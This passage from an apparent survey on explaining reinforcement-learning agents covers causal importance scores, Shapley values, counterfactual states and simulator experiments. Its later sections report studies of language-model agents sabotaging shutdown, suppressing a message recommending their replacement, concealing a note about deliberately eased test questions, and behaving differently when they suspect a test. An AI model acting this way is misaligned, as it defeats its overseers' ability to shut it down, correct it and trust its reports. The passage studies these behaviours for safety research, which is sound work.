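The method repeats this with δ subtracted and averages the two results. To cover longer periods, it chains copies of the graph, assuming that the equations stay the same over time.

Wang and colleagues compare their scores with saliency maps, which highlight the inputs to which a network's output is most sensitive and leave the other inputs as they were. In one of their examples,

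S2 = 2·S1 + U2
A = S1 − 2·S2² + other terms,

where S1 is 0.5 and U2 is −0.14, so S2 is 0.86. If S2 stays fixed, a small increase in S1 raises the action at a rate of 1. If S2 responds, the action falls at a rate of 5.88. The importance score is then about 5.88, which gives the size of the effect but hides its direction. The same happens with the braking agent. Raising the first speed from 9 to 10 has an importance of 1 for both actions, although it causes braking at the first step and prevents it at the second.

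The first experiment used a simulated field, where a fixed rule chose each day's irrigation from humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. Wang and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 1,000 trajectories and explained a day on which the rule supplied 0.67 units of water. Their method gave some importance to rainfall, which the rule doesn't use but which raises humidity. It also gave humidity more importance than a saliency map did, because humidity affects crop weight as well.

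The expected size of these effects can be calculated from the simulator's equations, which the paper includes. On that day, irrigation falls by about 0.60 per unit of humidity and 0.7·0.60 = 0.42 per unit of rain. Humidity's effect through crop weight changes the 0.60 by at most 0.03, so the two methods should differ little on humidity.

In the collision avoidance experiment, a car had to cover a fixed distance as quickly as possible and stop at the end. Its policy was to accelerate fully until the remaining distance reached a critical value, then brake fully. A saliency map gives the distance from the start no importance, since the policy uses only the remaining distance. The causal method gave both distances the same importance, with a peak of 0.502 around the switch to braking, because the distance from the start determines the remaining distance.

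The car's current and previous speeds had zero importance throughout, even though a faster car reaches the braking point sooner. This is probably because a small change in speed barely moves the car within one step. An effect that builds up over many steps can therefore be missing from a single-step score. With a larger δ, the distances had non-zero importance at more steps, but their peak importance was lower.

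The problem with small changes is worse in blackjack, because the agent can only draw a card or stick. Adding 1 to the player's total rarely changes that choice, so the total had zero importance at most steps. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second score based on the Q-value, the future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. This score measures how much the Q-value changes when the feature changes and the action responds.

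The second score was used to trace how earlier steps in a game affected the fourth decision. The player's total and the dealer's card each had about the same importance at every earlier step, since a point added early usually stays in the total. Past actions mattered less the further back they were.

An importance score based on Q-values can also highlight the wrong feature. Suppose the reward is 100·S2 + a·S1, where the action a is between −1 and 1. The best action depends only on the sign of S1, but the Q-value is far more sensitive to S2. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default, with the Q-value score as a supplement.

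The most complex experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state features. While the craft fell freely, its angle, rotation and horizontal speed were important. Vertical speed became more important as the craft slowed its descent, and horizontal position and speed mattered at touchdown. The importance scores were similar to those from saliency maps except for position and angle, which also affect whether the craft's legs touch the ground. During the descent, the angle one step earlier was generally more important than the current angle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the earlier angle's cascading effect on the trajectory.

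The researchers mostly judged the scores by whether the scores made sense. Because all four environments are simulators, they could also have changed a feature, rerun the simulation and compared the true effect with their score. They acknowledge that errors in the fitted equations would bias the scores, and that the method may work poorly on images, where very many features interact.

### Explaining the action, the forecast and the result

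Shapley values measure a feature's contribution by hiding it instead of changing it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier studies of agents had used Shapley values without working out what they meant. Some had applied SHAP to the value function, which predicts an agent's total future reward. The resulting Shapley values explain that prediction, but not how the features affect what the agent does or how well it performs.

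An extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), defines v(C) separately for three targets, where v(C) is the value when the agent has access to only the features in the set C. Let s be the state to explain, π(a | s) the probability that the agent chooses action a in s, and V(s) the predicted return from s.

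- Action: v(C) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C].
- Predicted return: v(C) = E[V(S) | S_C = s_C].
- Achieved return: v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent uses the action probabilities from the first formula whenever it is in s, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

The averages cover the states that the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Shapley's formula then turns v into credits.

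Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The reward is -1 for each move and 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

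| Junction | Target | Nothing known | Arrow, distance or both known | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First | Achieved return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
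| Second | Achieved return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first sign affects which way the car turns but not how well it does, because both turns are equally good. The sign also lowers the predicted return, since it shows that the car is still far from its destination.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always zero and every square gets zero credit for the prediction. But when the opponent has two squares in a row, the agent must see them to block, and those squares get the most credit for the achieved return.

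A feature can also have credits of opposite signs for different targets. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets positive credit for the next action and the achieved return, but it gets negative credit for the predicted return because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

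The achieved return includes everything that happens later in the episode, but the agent loses information only in the state being explained. Beechey and colleagues also have a version that hides the features in every state. In a small grid world, this version gave the horizontal coordinate an average credit of 1.43 and the vertical coordinate 0.64. But in the single-state version, the vertical coordinate had a negative credit in one square, because an agent that knew only this coordinate was more likely to go the wrong way.

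An agent's action credits always average to zero over all the states it visits, so their average can't summarise its behaviour. The credits measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and those departures cancel out. For example, the arrow's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

The table gives the distance half the credit for each turn, even though the car follows only the arrow, because conditioning splits the credit between features that carry the same information. Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditioning to independent filling, which would show the policy nonexistent signs, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. But the agent's policy affects which states the averages cover, so if retraining changes the route, the credits at a junction can change even if the car still turns the same way there.

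Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms. The version for achieved return is the closest to a causal effect, because it changes the policy in one state and measures the return that follows. But it measures the effect of hiding the sign from the car, not of putting up a different sign.

As with predictors, exact calculation quickly requires too much computation. A 4-by-4 Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit for exact calculation. In the game they examined, the most credit for both the action and the achieved return went to one square, which held the only clue that settled where the second mine was.

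To handle larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the credits. One network receives a state with some features masked and predicts the agent's action probabilities. States that look the same after masking give the network the same input, so its best prediction is the average of the action probabilities across those states. This average is the v(C) that the Shapley formula needs. A second network learns to predict the credits, so it can explain a new state without repeating the whole calculation.

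The achieved return is harder to estimate because every combination of state and known features defines a slightly different policy, whose return has to be learnt. Beechey and Şimşek train a single network for all these policies, with the state to explain and the known features as extra inputs. They also have to update the estimates whenever further training changes the agent's policy. They prove that the action credits are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, which may not happen in practice.

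### Observations that would have led to another action

Counterfactual explanations for agents usually describe a different state in which the agent would have chosen another action. Olson and colleagues proposed generating such states with a neural network in *Counterfactual state explanations for reinforcement learning agents via generative deep learning* (2021). Wang and colleagues, who advocate a competing method, object that the method ignores causal relations between the features of a state, so the generated state may be impossible.

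A later method, GANterfactual-RL, groups recorded states by the action the agent took in each. One network learns to turn a state from one group into a similar state from another. A second network learns to distinguish generated states from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated states more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent could ever reach them.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the definition of counterfactual explanations used for predictors doesn't carry over to agents, because agents act in sequence and have goals and plans. In their method RACCER, the distance between two states includes the number of actions needed to get from one to the other.

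The braking agent doesn't brake at a speed of 9, and the nearest whole-number speed at which it would is 10. But the car can only gain 3 or lose 2 in one step, so it needs two actions to get from 9 to 10 (first to 12, then down to 10) and only one to reach 12. Counting actions therefore changes the nearest speed at which the agent would brake from 10 to 12.

RACCER also prefers paths that the agent's policy is likely to follow and that lead reliably to the intended state when the environment is partly random. One version, RACCER-Advance, searches forwards from the present state. For the car at speed 9, it could find that the agent will brake at the next step, when the speed reaches 12. This is closer to a forecast than to a counterfactual, because it doesn't show what would have made the agent brake now.

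Another version, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and tries different past actions. Suppose the car's speed was 10, it braked, and its speed is now 8 and it isn't braking. If it had not braked at 10, its speed would now be 13 and it would be braking. This explains the agent's present action by its earlier one, which a single-step method can't do. But the agent always brakes at 10, so this alternative past conflicts with the preference for likely paths. The same conflict arises for any policy without randomness, since any changed sequence of past actions includes at least one action the agent would not have taken.

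### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. It loses 100 points for each bike a station is short and 0.01 points for each bike it moves. Each state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

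The researchers chose 100 of the 306 states the agent encountered, preferring those where the best action was much better than the worst. In 99 per cent of cases, each method found a state in which the agent would take a different action.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
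| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

The plausibility test checked only three rules: a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity, lend out more than its capacity, or have a shortage larger than its capacity. The RACCER methods pass automatically because they find their states by running the simulator. GANterfactual-RL's score of 82 per cent is probably too high, since a state can obey all three rules even if the system would never reach it.

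None of the explanations was short. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. A search through the simulator tends to change many features because time passes with each action, and the weather and demand may also change. The comparison didn't include a user study, so it doesn't show whether people would find a dozen changes helpful.

The choice between the methods also depends on whether there is an environment in which to try out actions. RACCER needs one, while GANterfactual-RL needs only recorded data. To use RACCER, Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the bike simulator so that they could restart it from any intermediate state.

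Reachability is a sensible requirement for understanding an agent's normal behaviour, but it can exclude cases that matter for safety. For example, an engineer may want to know what the car does if its speedometer sticks at 5 just after it has braked. The agent never receives that combination of inputs in normal operation, so a search limited to reachable states would miss it.

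## Testing a claim about an agent by experiment in a simulator

Anyone with a simulator and a copy of an agent can test claims about the agent's behaviour much as medical researchers test drugs. They make one change in randomly chosen runs, leave everything else alone, and compare the results with the other runs. For example, an engineer can make a self-driving car's speedometer stick in the simulator and see what the car does. They don't need to see inside the agent's network, and because the agent keeps acting after the change, the results include the change's later effects.

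### From a claim to an experiment

Some claims about an agent can't be settled by observation alone. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze that has a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. An agent that always collects the pill may be heading for it, or may have learnt to turn left on sand and right on grass, since both rules produce the same trajectories.

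An experiment can separate them in five steps.

1. Write the claim so that it can fail. "The agent understands the maze" rules nothing out. "The agent goes to the pill, whatever the floor" predicts that moving the pill will change where the agent goes.
2. Choose what to change. Here the pill moves to the other arm and the floor stays the same.
3. Randomise the change. For each rollout, the analyst draws one of the two ordinary mazes at random and then tosses a coin to decide whether to move the pill. Apart from chance, the rollouts with and without the move then differ only in the pill's position and its effects.
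4. Run enough rollouts, with the number fixed in advance.
5. Compare the outcomes, using a measure chosen before seeing them.

Déletang and colleagues did this with two agents and 1,000 rollouts. They had trained agent A only in the two ordinary mazes and agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left (ordinary mazes) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
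| Goes right when the pill is on the right (ordinary mazes) | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when an intervention puts the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when an intervention puts the pill on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |

In the ordinary mazes, the agents seem to behave the same way. But when the pill's position no longer depends on the floor, agent A finds the pill only about half the time. Setting the floor at random confirms that A relies on the floor, which almost completely determines which way A turns and has no visible effect on B.

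The 53.6 per cent comes from backdoor adjustment over the two floor types, so it depends partly on how often the agent goes left on grass when the pill is on the left. Ordinary mazes never combine grass with a pill on the left, so the analyst has to create that case to measure how often the agent goes left in it.

The recurring entries of 99.6 per cent probably mean that the agent never failed in those rollouts. Déletang and colleagues use a flat prior, so k successes in n rollouts give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If 1,000 rollouts divide evenly among four combinations, each combination gets 250, and 250 successes give an estimate of 251/252, or 99.6 per cent.

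### How many rollouts are enough

Chance differences between rollouts can look like an effect. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 10 percentage points, say from 45 to 55 per cent. By convention she accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For success rates p0 and p1, she needs roughly

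n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p0·(1 − p0) + p1·(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

rollouts in each condition. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The result is about 390 rollouts per condition, or 780 in total. A difference of 5 points would take about 1,570 per condition and a difference of 20 points only about 95.

An analyst using a simulator can also reduce the number of rollouts she needs in a way that isn't possible in a clinical trial. She can start two rollouts from the same random seed, the number that determines all the simulator's random draws, and make the change in only one of them. Both rollouts then begin with the same maze and starting position, and use the same random numbers. If ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes, she needs about 390·(1 − ρ) pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, she needs 195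 pairs, which halves the total number of rollouts. Pairing doesn't reduce the total if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and the correlation often falls in long episodes because the same random numbers may affect different events after the two rollouts diverge.

The formula assumes independent observations. A thousand frames from one episode contain much less information than a thousand episodes, because each frame resembles the one before. A thousand rollouts of one trained network also provide little evidence about the training method. To claim that training in biased mazes produces agents that follow the floor, one would have to train several agents and test each one.

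### Saliency maps as a source of claims

Many claims about game-playing agents start from a saliency map of the screen, which shows the most influential pixels brightest. One method blurs a small patch, runs the network again, and colours the patch according to how much the output changed. Other methods mask whole objects or calculate the output's slope with respect to each pixel.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also tried to explain its behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental support.

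Two of those three came from simple changes to a game. One group suspected that its Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised routes, so it added a pellet beside a path from training, and the agent carried on without eating it. In Space Invaders, the group inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent in an underwater game noticed a diver but had "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute that.

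Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed, testable form: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learnt a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. They also distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes besides the pixels.

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch is one example.
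- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept that the claim is about, such as when the whole scene is reflected.
- A "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes other relevant things too, as a thick finger presses two keys. Moving the player to a new position can do this.

Saliency maps mostly rely on distorting the image. They can accurately show how the network reacts to a blurred patch, but claims about tunnels or enemies are about the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested three such claims in Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. They used agents without memory and made three kinds of saliency map for each test.

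The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps then highlight the tunnel, and people have taken this as evidence that the agent aims at it. If the agent recognises tunnels, sliding the whole wall sideways should barely change the tunnel's brightness on the map. But the tunnel became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the brightness pattern still didn't carry over to the new position. Saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence of a general ability to recognise tunnels. The test didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, which would have tested aiming more directly.

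The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged 50 runs for each change.

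All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, so its behaviour depended on the displayed score. But the score stayed about as bright on the maps as in normal play. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly marked the score as influential, but it gave almost no information about what would happen if the score changed.

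The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learnt to avoid them. The researchers first compared the enemies' distance and salience over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer and further away. They report no substantial correlation between distance and salience in ordinary play, and that moving the enemies had no effect on their salience.

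The appendix reports less clear results for ordinary play. On the maps made by blurring, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were nearer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies gave correlations between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varies during a game may therefore have produced the pattern in ordinary play, which someone who had only watched could easily have mistaken for an effect of distance.

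Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but don't explain behaviour by themselves. Researchers can use the maps to find a claim to start an experiment with.

### Where an agent keeps its memory

An experiment can also show where an agent stores information. In a second maze from Déletang and colleagues, the agent sees a tile at the start of a wide corridor. Grass means the reward is at the left end of the maze, and sand means it is at the right end. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn.

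An agent that always turns correctly may be remembering the cue, or it may be walking along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand. In the second case, its position records the cue, and at the end it only has to follow the wall it is next to. To test this, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall when it was near the end of the corridor. They tested an agent with a memory layer and one without, using 1,000 rollouts with the push and 1,000 without.

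| Reaches the correct end | Cue | Not pushed | Pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory | Grass | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Agent with memory | Sand | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Agent without memory | Grass | 99.0% | 10.7% |
| Agent without memory | Sand | 97.7% | 0.4% |

An agent that was only confused by a push would still choose correctly about half the time. The agent without memory chose correctly far less often, because it followed the new wall to the wrong end. For this agent, the cue affected the final turn almost entirely through the mediator, the agent's position in the corridor. The agent with memory also normally walked along the wall on the reward's side, so its route did not distinguish it from the agent without memory.

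The researchers knew the right answer here because an agent without a memory layer can't remember anything internally. This makes the case a useful check on the method, although the suspicious variable would be harder to find in a more complex environment.

### Tracing a pathway

The third maze that Déletang and colleagues analyse in detail has a reward behind a door, which is open or closed at random. If the door is closed, the agent needs a key to open it. The researchers trained agent A with both open and closed doors and agent B only with closed ones. Both agents almost always get the reward, and the question is whether the state of the door affects their choice to fetch the key.

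| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the reward | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Gets the reward in rollouts where it took the key | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward in rollouts where it left the key | 98.9% | 44.5% |
| Gets the reward when an intervention gives it the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward when an intervention withholds the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |
| Takes the key when an intervention closes the door | 99.8% | 99.8% |
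| Takes the key when an intervention opens the door | 51.3% | 99.6% |

From observation alone, the key seems slightly harmful to agent A. The door is a confounder because A almost never leaves the key unless the door is open, and then it doesn't need the key. Withholding the key lowers A's success rate to 49.7 per cent, roughly the expected share of rollouts with an open door. B's 44.5 per cent deserves little weight because B almost always takes the key, so there are hardly any rollouts without it.

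The last two rows answer the question about the door. Opening it makes A take the key about half as often and makes almost no difference to B. To express this as an effect on the reward, Déletang and colleagues chain the two steps together:

f(door) = P(reward | do(key)) · P(key | do(door)) + P(reward | do(no key)) · P(no key | do(door)).

For agent A with the door closed, this is 0.979·0.998 + 0.497·0.002 = 0.978. With the door open, it is 0.979·0.513 + 0.497·0.487 = 0.744. The difference of 23.4 points is the estimated effect of the door on the reward through the key. For agent B, the estimated effect is 0.1 points.

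The chained formula gives 23.4 by averaging the value of the key over open and closed doors. Taking the key less often would lower agent A's success rate by about 47 points if the door were closed and by almost nothing if it were open, which averages to roughly that figure. The formula correctly shows that A's decision about the key depends on the door, but 23.4 is not the size of the effect in either situation. It also doesn't mean that opening the door makes A fail more often, since A succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time with an open door and 96.0 per cent with a closed one.

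The paper also describes three shorter cases. In the first, an agent trained to find rewards in the southern quarter of a room succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time there, but only 23.0 per cent when an intervention moved the reward to the northern quarter. In the second, an unknown agent picked up a red pill in one room. A model built from agents with known preferences gave a 99.2 per cent probability that the agent would also have picked red if the other room had been open instead. In the third, two agents moved together, and observation alone gave each a 50 per cent probability of being the leader. When the red agent was pushed left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82.3 per cent.

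### What limits these experiments

A person still has to come up with the hypothesis to test. Moving the pill in the first maze shows that agent A isn't following it, but someone has to think of the floor as an alternative explanation. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the floor was easy to spot, that other cases will generally be harder, and that they didn't know how to automate the search. They also report the number of rollouts but no confidence intervals. This matters little for a gap of 46 points, but a rare failure could go unnoticed.

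A simulator also leaves out some features of the real world. If real grass varies in colour and simulated grass doesn't, an agent could depend on the exact shade and no experiment in the simulator would reveal it. The result of an experiment applies to the agent in the simulator, and extending it to the real world requires assuming that the simulator reproduces whatever the agent reacts to.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory. An agent that remembers earlier frames could learn during the game that the displayed score keeps jumping and stop relying on it, so the tenth change would have a different effect from the first. Making one change per episode and clearing the agent's memory between episodes avoids most of this problem, but then the experiment provides little evidence about how the agent would respond to a lasting change.

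### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A language model can act as an agent when software lets it issue commands, read the results and continue. Its memory is mainly the text of the episode so far, and its surroundings are instructions, files and messages. Researchers can edit any of these and rerun the episode many times, so they can do the same kind of experiment.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it learnt that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when it was instructed to allow it. Such models may be trying to preserve themselves, or they may have received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without being told which matters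 more.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second explanation by changing the instructions and running Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,000 episodes in each condition. It counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem after the shutdown warning.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
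| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which Palisade's measure would not have counted as resistance, so the 7 per cent doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500 episodes each.

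Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind then tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that this wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, used Palisade's code and measure with o4-mini. The model resisted in 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4 per cent that Palisade had reported from 1,000. It resisted in none of another 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind observed no non-compliance in 1,000 episodes, but that result is compatible with a true non-compliance rate of about 0.3 per cent.

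These results show that instructions have a large effect, but don't fully explain why. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority removes an ambiguity, but it also gives a stronger order. A model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown and a stronger tendency to follow explicit orders would behave the same way. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected similarly that the model may still have recognised that staying on helps it reach its goal, but given more weight to the instruction. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing a particular task explains the data without any general drive for self-preservation, though the experiment doesn't rule out such a drive.

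The control in which shutdown came after the task is better evidence against a general drive, because the original instructions stayed the same and the model still lost only its own continued operation by complying. The test with wiping and replacement is weaker evidence, because Google DeepMind added the threat only to the clear instructions, under which the model already complied every time. If the threat made resistance slightly more likely, the effect might have shown up under the instructions that produced 84 per cent compliance, where compliance had more room to rise or fall.

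### Changing many things independently

An experimenter can test whether a threat matters by varying it independently of the instructions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute, using 11 environments in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

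The researchers varied 12 factors randomly and independently. They called six of them strategic, because these affect what an agent pursuing its own goals would gain or lose by misbehaving. Examples are a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals, and whether anybody will review the model's actions. The non-strategic factors included instructions to consult humans, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

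They then estimated all the effects together with a logistic regression:

log odds of misbehaviour = b + c1(F1) + … + c12(F12).

The odds are the probability of misbehaviour divided by the probability of its absence. Each c is the effect of one factor, and b sets the starting level for a model and environment. Using odds makes rare and common behaviours easier to compare. Doubling the odds raises a 1 per cent rate to about 2 per cent, and a 33 per cent rate to about 50 per cent.

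Giving the model a goal and creating a conflict with the humans' goals were the two strongest strategic factors. Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. Where these factors had a clear effect in a single model and environment, they increased misbehaviour 92 per cent of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything also had less consistent effects, and they were small overall. Järviniemi and colleagues take this last result as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but note that they had described this factor less prominently than the conflicts and threats.

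For most models, strategic factors accounted for 30 to 70 per cent of what the regression explained. That share depends on which 12 factors the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how strategic the models are in general.

The first versions of the study's environments usually produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This tuning can bias later comparisons. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour, the drop may occur only because the scenario was tuned with the threat in place. Any other change might have had the same effect. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis, and they reduced the risk by testing each modification on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

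A well-measured effect doesn't show why an agent acted as it did. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user wanted to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as misbehaviour but may have been a reasonable response to a tense situation. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, concludes that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly indicate genuine misalignment. The full paper, however, states that it provides no direct evidence on such deeper questions.

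### Causes that hide one another

The regression adds up the separate effects of factors, so it can't capture effects that depend on a combination of them. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, found a case where combinations matter. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. While editing, it found a legal document revealing that the company's main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs, but in none when the document contained nothing troubling.

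Removing the ethically troubling details reduced the rate to 35 per cent, a much larger drop than any other single change produced in the main comparison. The effect of moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden depended on what else the researchers had removed.

| Other reasons for concern in the documents | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All present | 65% | 59% |
| Several removed | 18% | 13% |
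| Several removed, including signs that the company had misled investors | 19% | 3% |

Someone who changed only the country would probably have concluded that the country didn't matter. But when there were fewer other reasons to warn the investors, changing the country made a difference of 16 points. Researchers can similarly miss an activation's effect when they patch only one of two activations that carry the same information.

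The model's own explanations were a poor guide to the size of these effects. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97 per cent and ethical concerns in 84 per cent, yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect. The model also gave warnings at different rates depending on the recipient, in 88 per cent of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29 per cent for a reporter and 11 per cent for landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was mainly protecting people with money at stake. But changing the recipient may be a fat-hand intervention, because it also changes what a normal email to that person would contain.

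Another experiment was designed to rule out such a side effect. A model taking a maths test found a note saying that somebody had made the questions too easy, to prevent the military from using the model in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, DeepSeek R1 concealed the note in 46.9 per cent of runs if an earlier copy of itself had written it, but in 7.4 per cent if a whistleblowing employee had. For other models, the rate fell by at most half when the author was the employee instead of the earlier copy.

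R1 might have concealed the copy's note more often because it found the copy more believable. To test this, the researchers checked how often its written reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and found similar rates of 12.2 and 16.6 per cent. They also ran a version in which the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun. R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the question covered the note. The researchers favour the explanation that R1 tries to be consistent with what it believes it did before.

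Accidental features of a scenario can mislead this kind of investigation. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* warns that conflicting directives and nudges in the environment often produce behaviour that looks interesting but reveals little about a model's motives. *Model Incrimination* notes that a worrying action may come from confusion, and uses six environments to practise distinguishing confusion from other explanations.

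Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. Aditya and Gerson excluded runs of the email experiment in which the model mentioned being tested. This can bias the comparison, because the suspicion arises after the researchers have changed the scenario and may depend on the change. If it does, the remaining runs are no longer randomly split between the two conditions. The bias is probably small here, since fewer than 10 per cent of runs mentioned a test and the model behaved almost the same way in those runs as in the others. A safer approach is to compare all the runs first, then check whether the result changes without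 the runs that mention a test.

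## Reconstructing what would have happened in one recorded episode

Experiments in a simulator show how an agent tends to behave over many episodes. People also ask about a single past episode, for example, whether a patient who died in hospital would have lived with different treatment. Analysts can't rerun that episode because nobody saved the random events that shaped it, so they have to infer those events from the record and then replay the episode with other actions. This means applying the three-step counterfactual calculation at every time step.

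### Why transition probabilities are not enough

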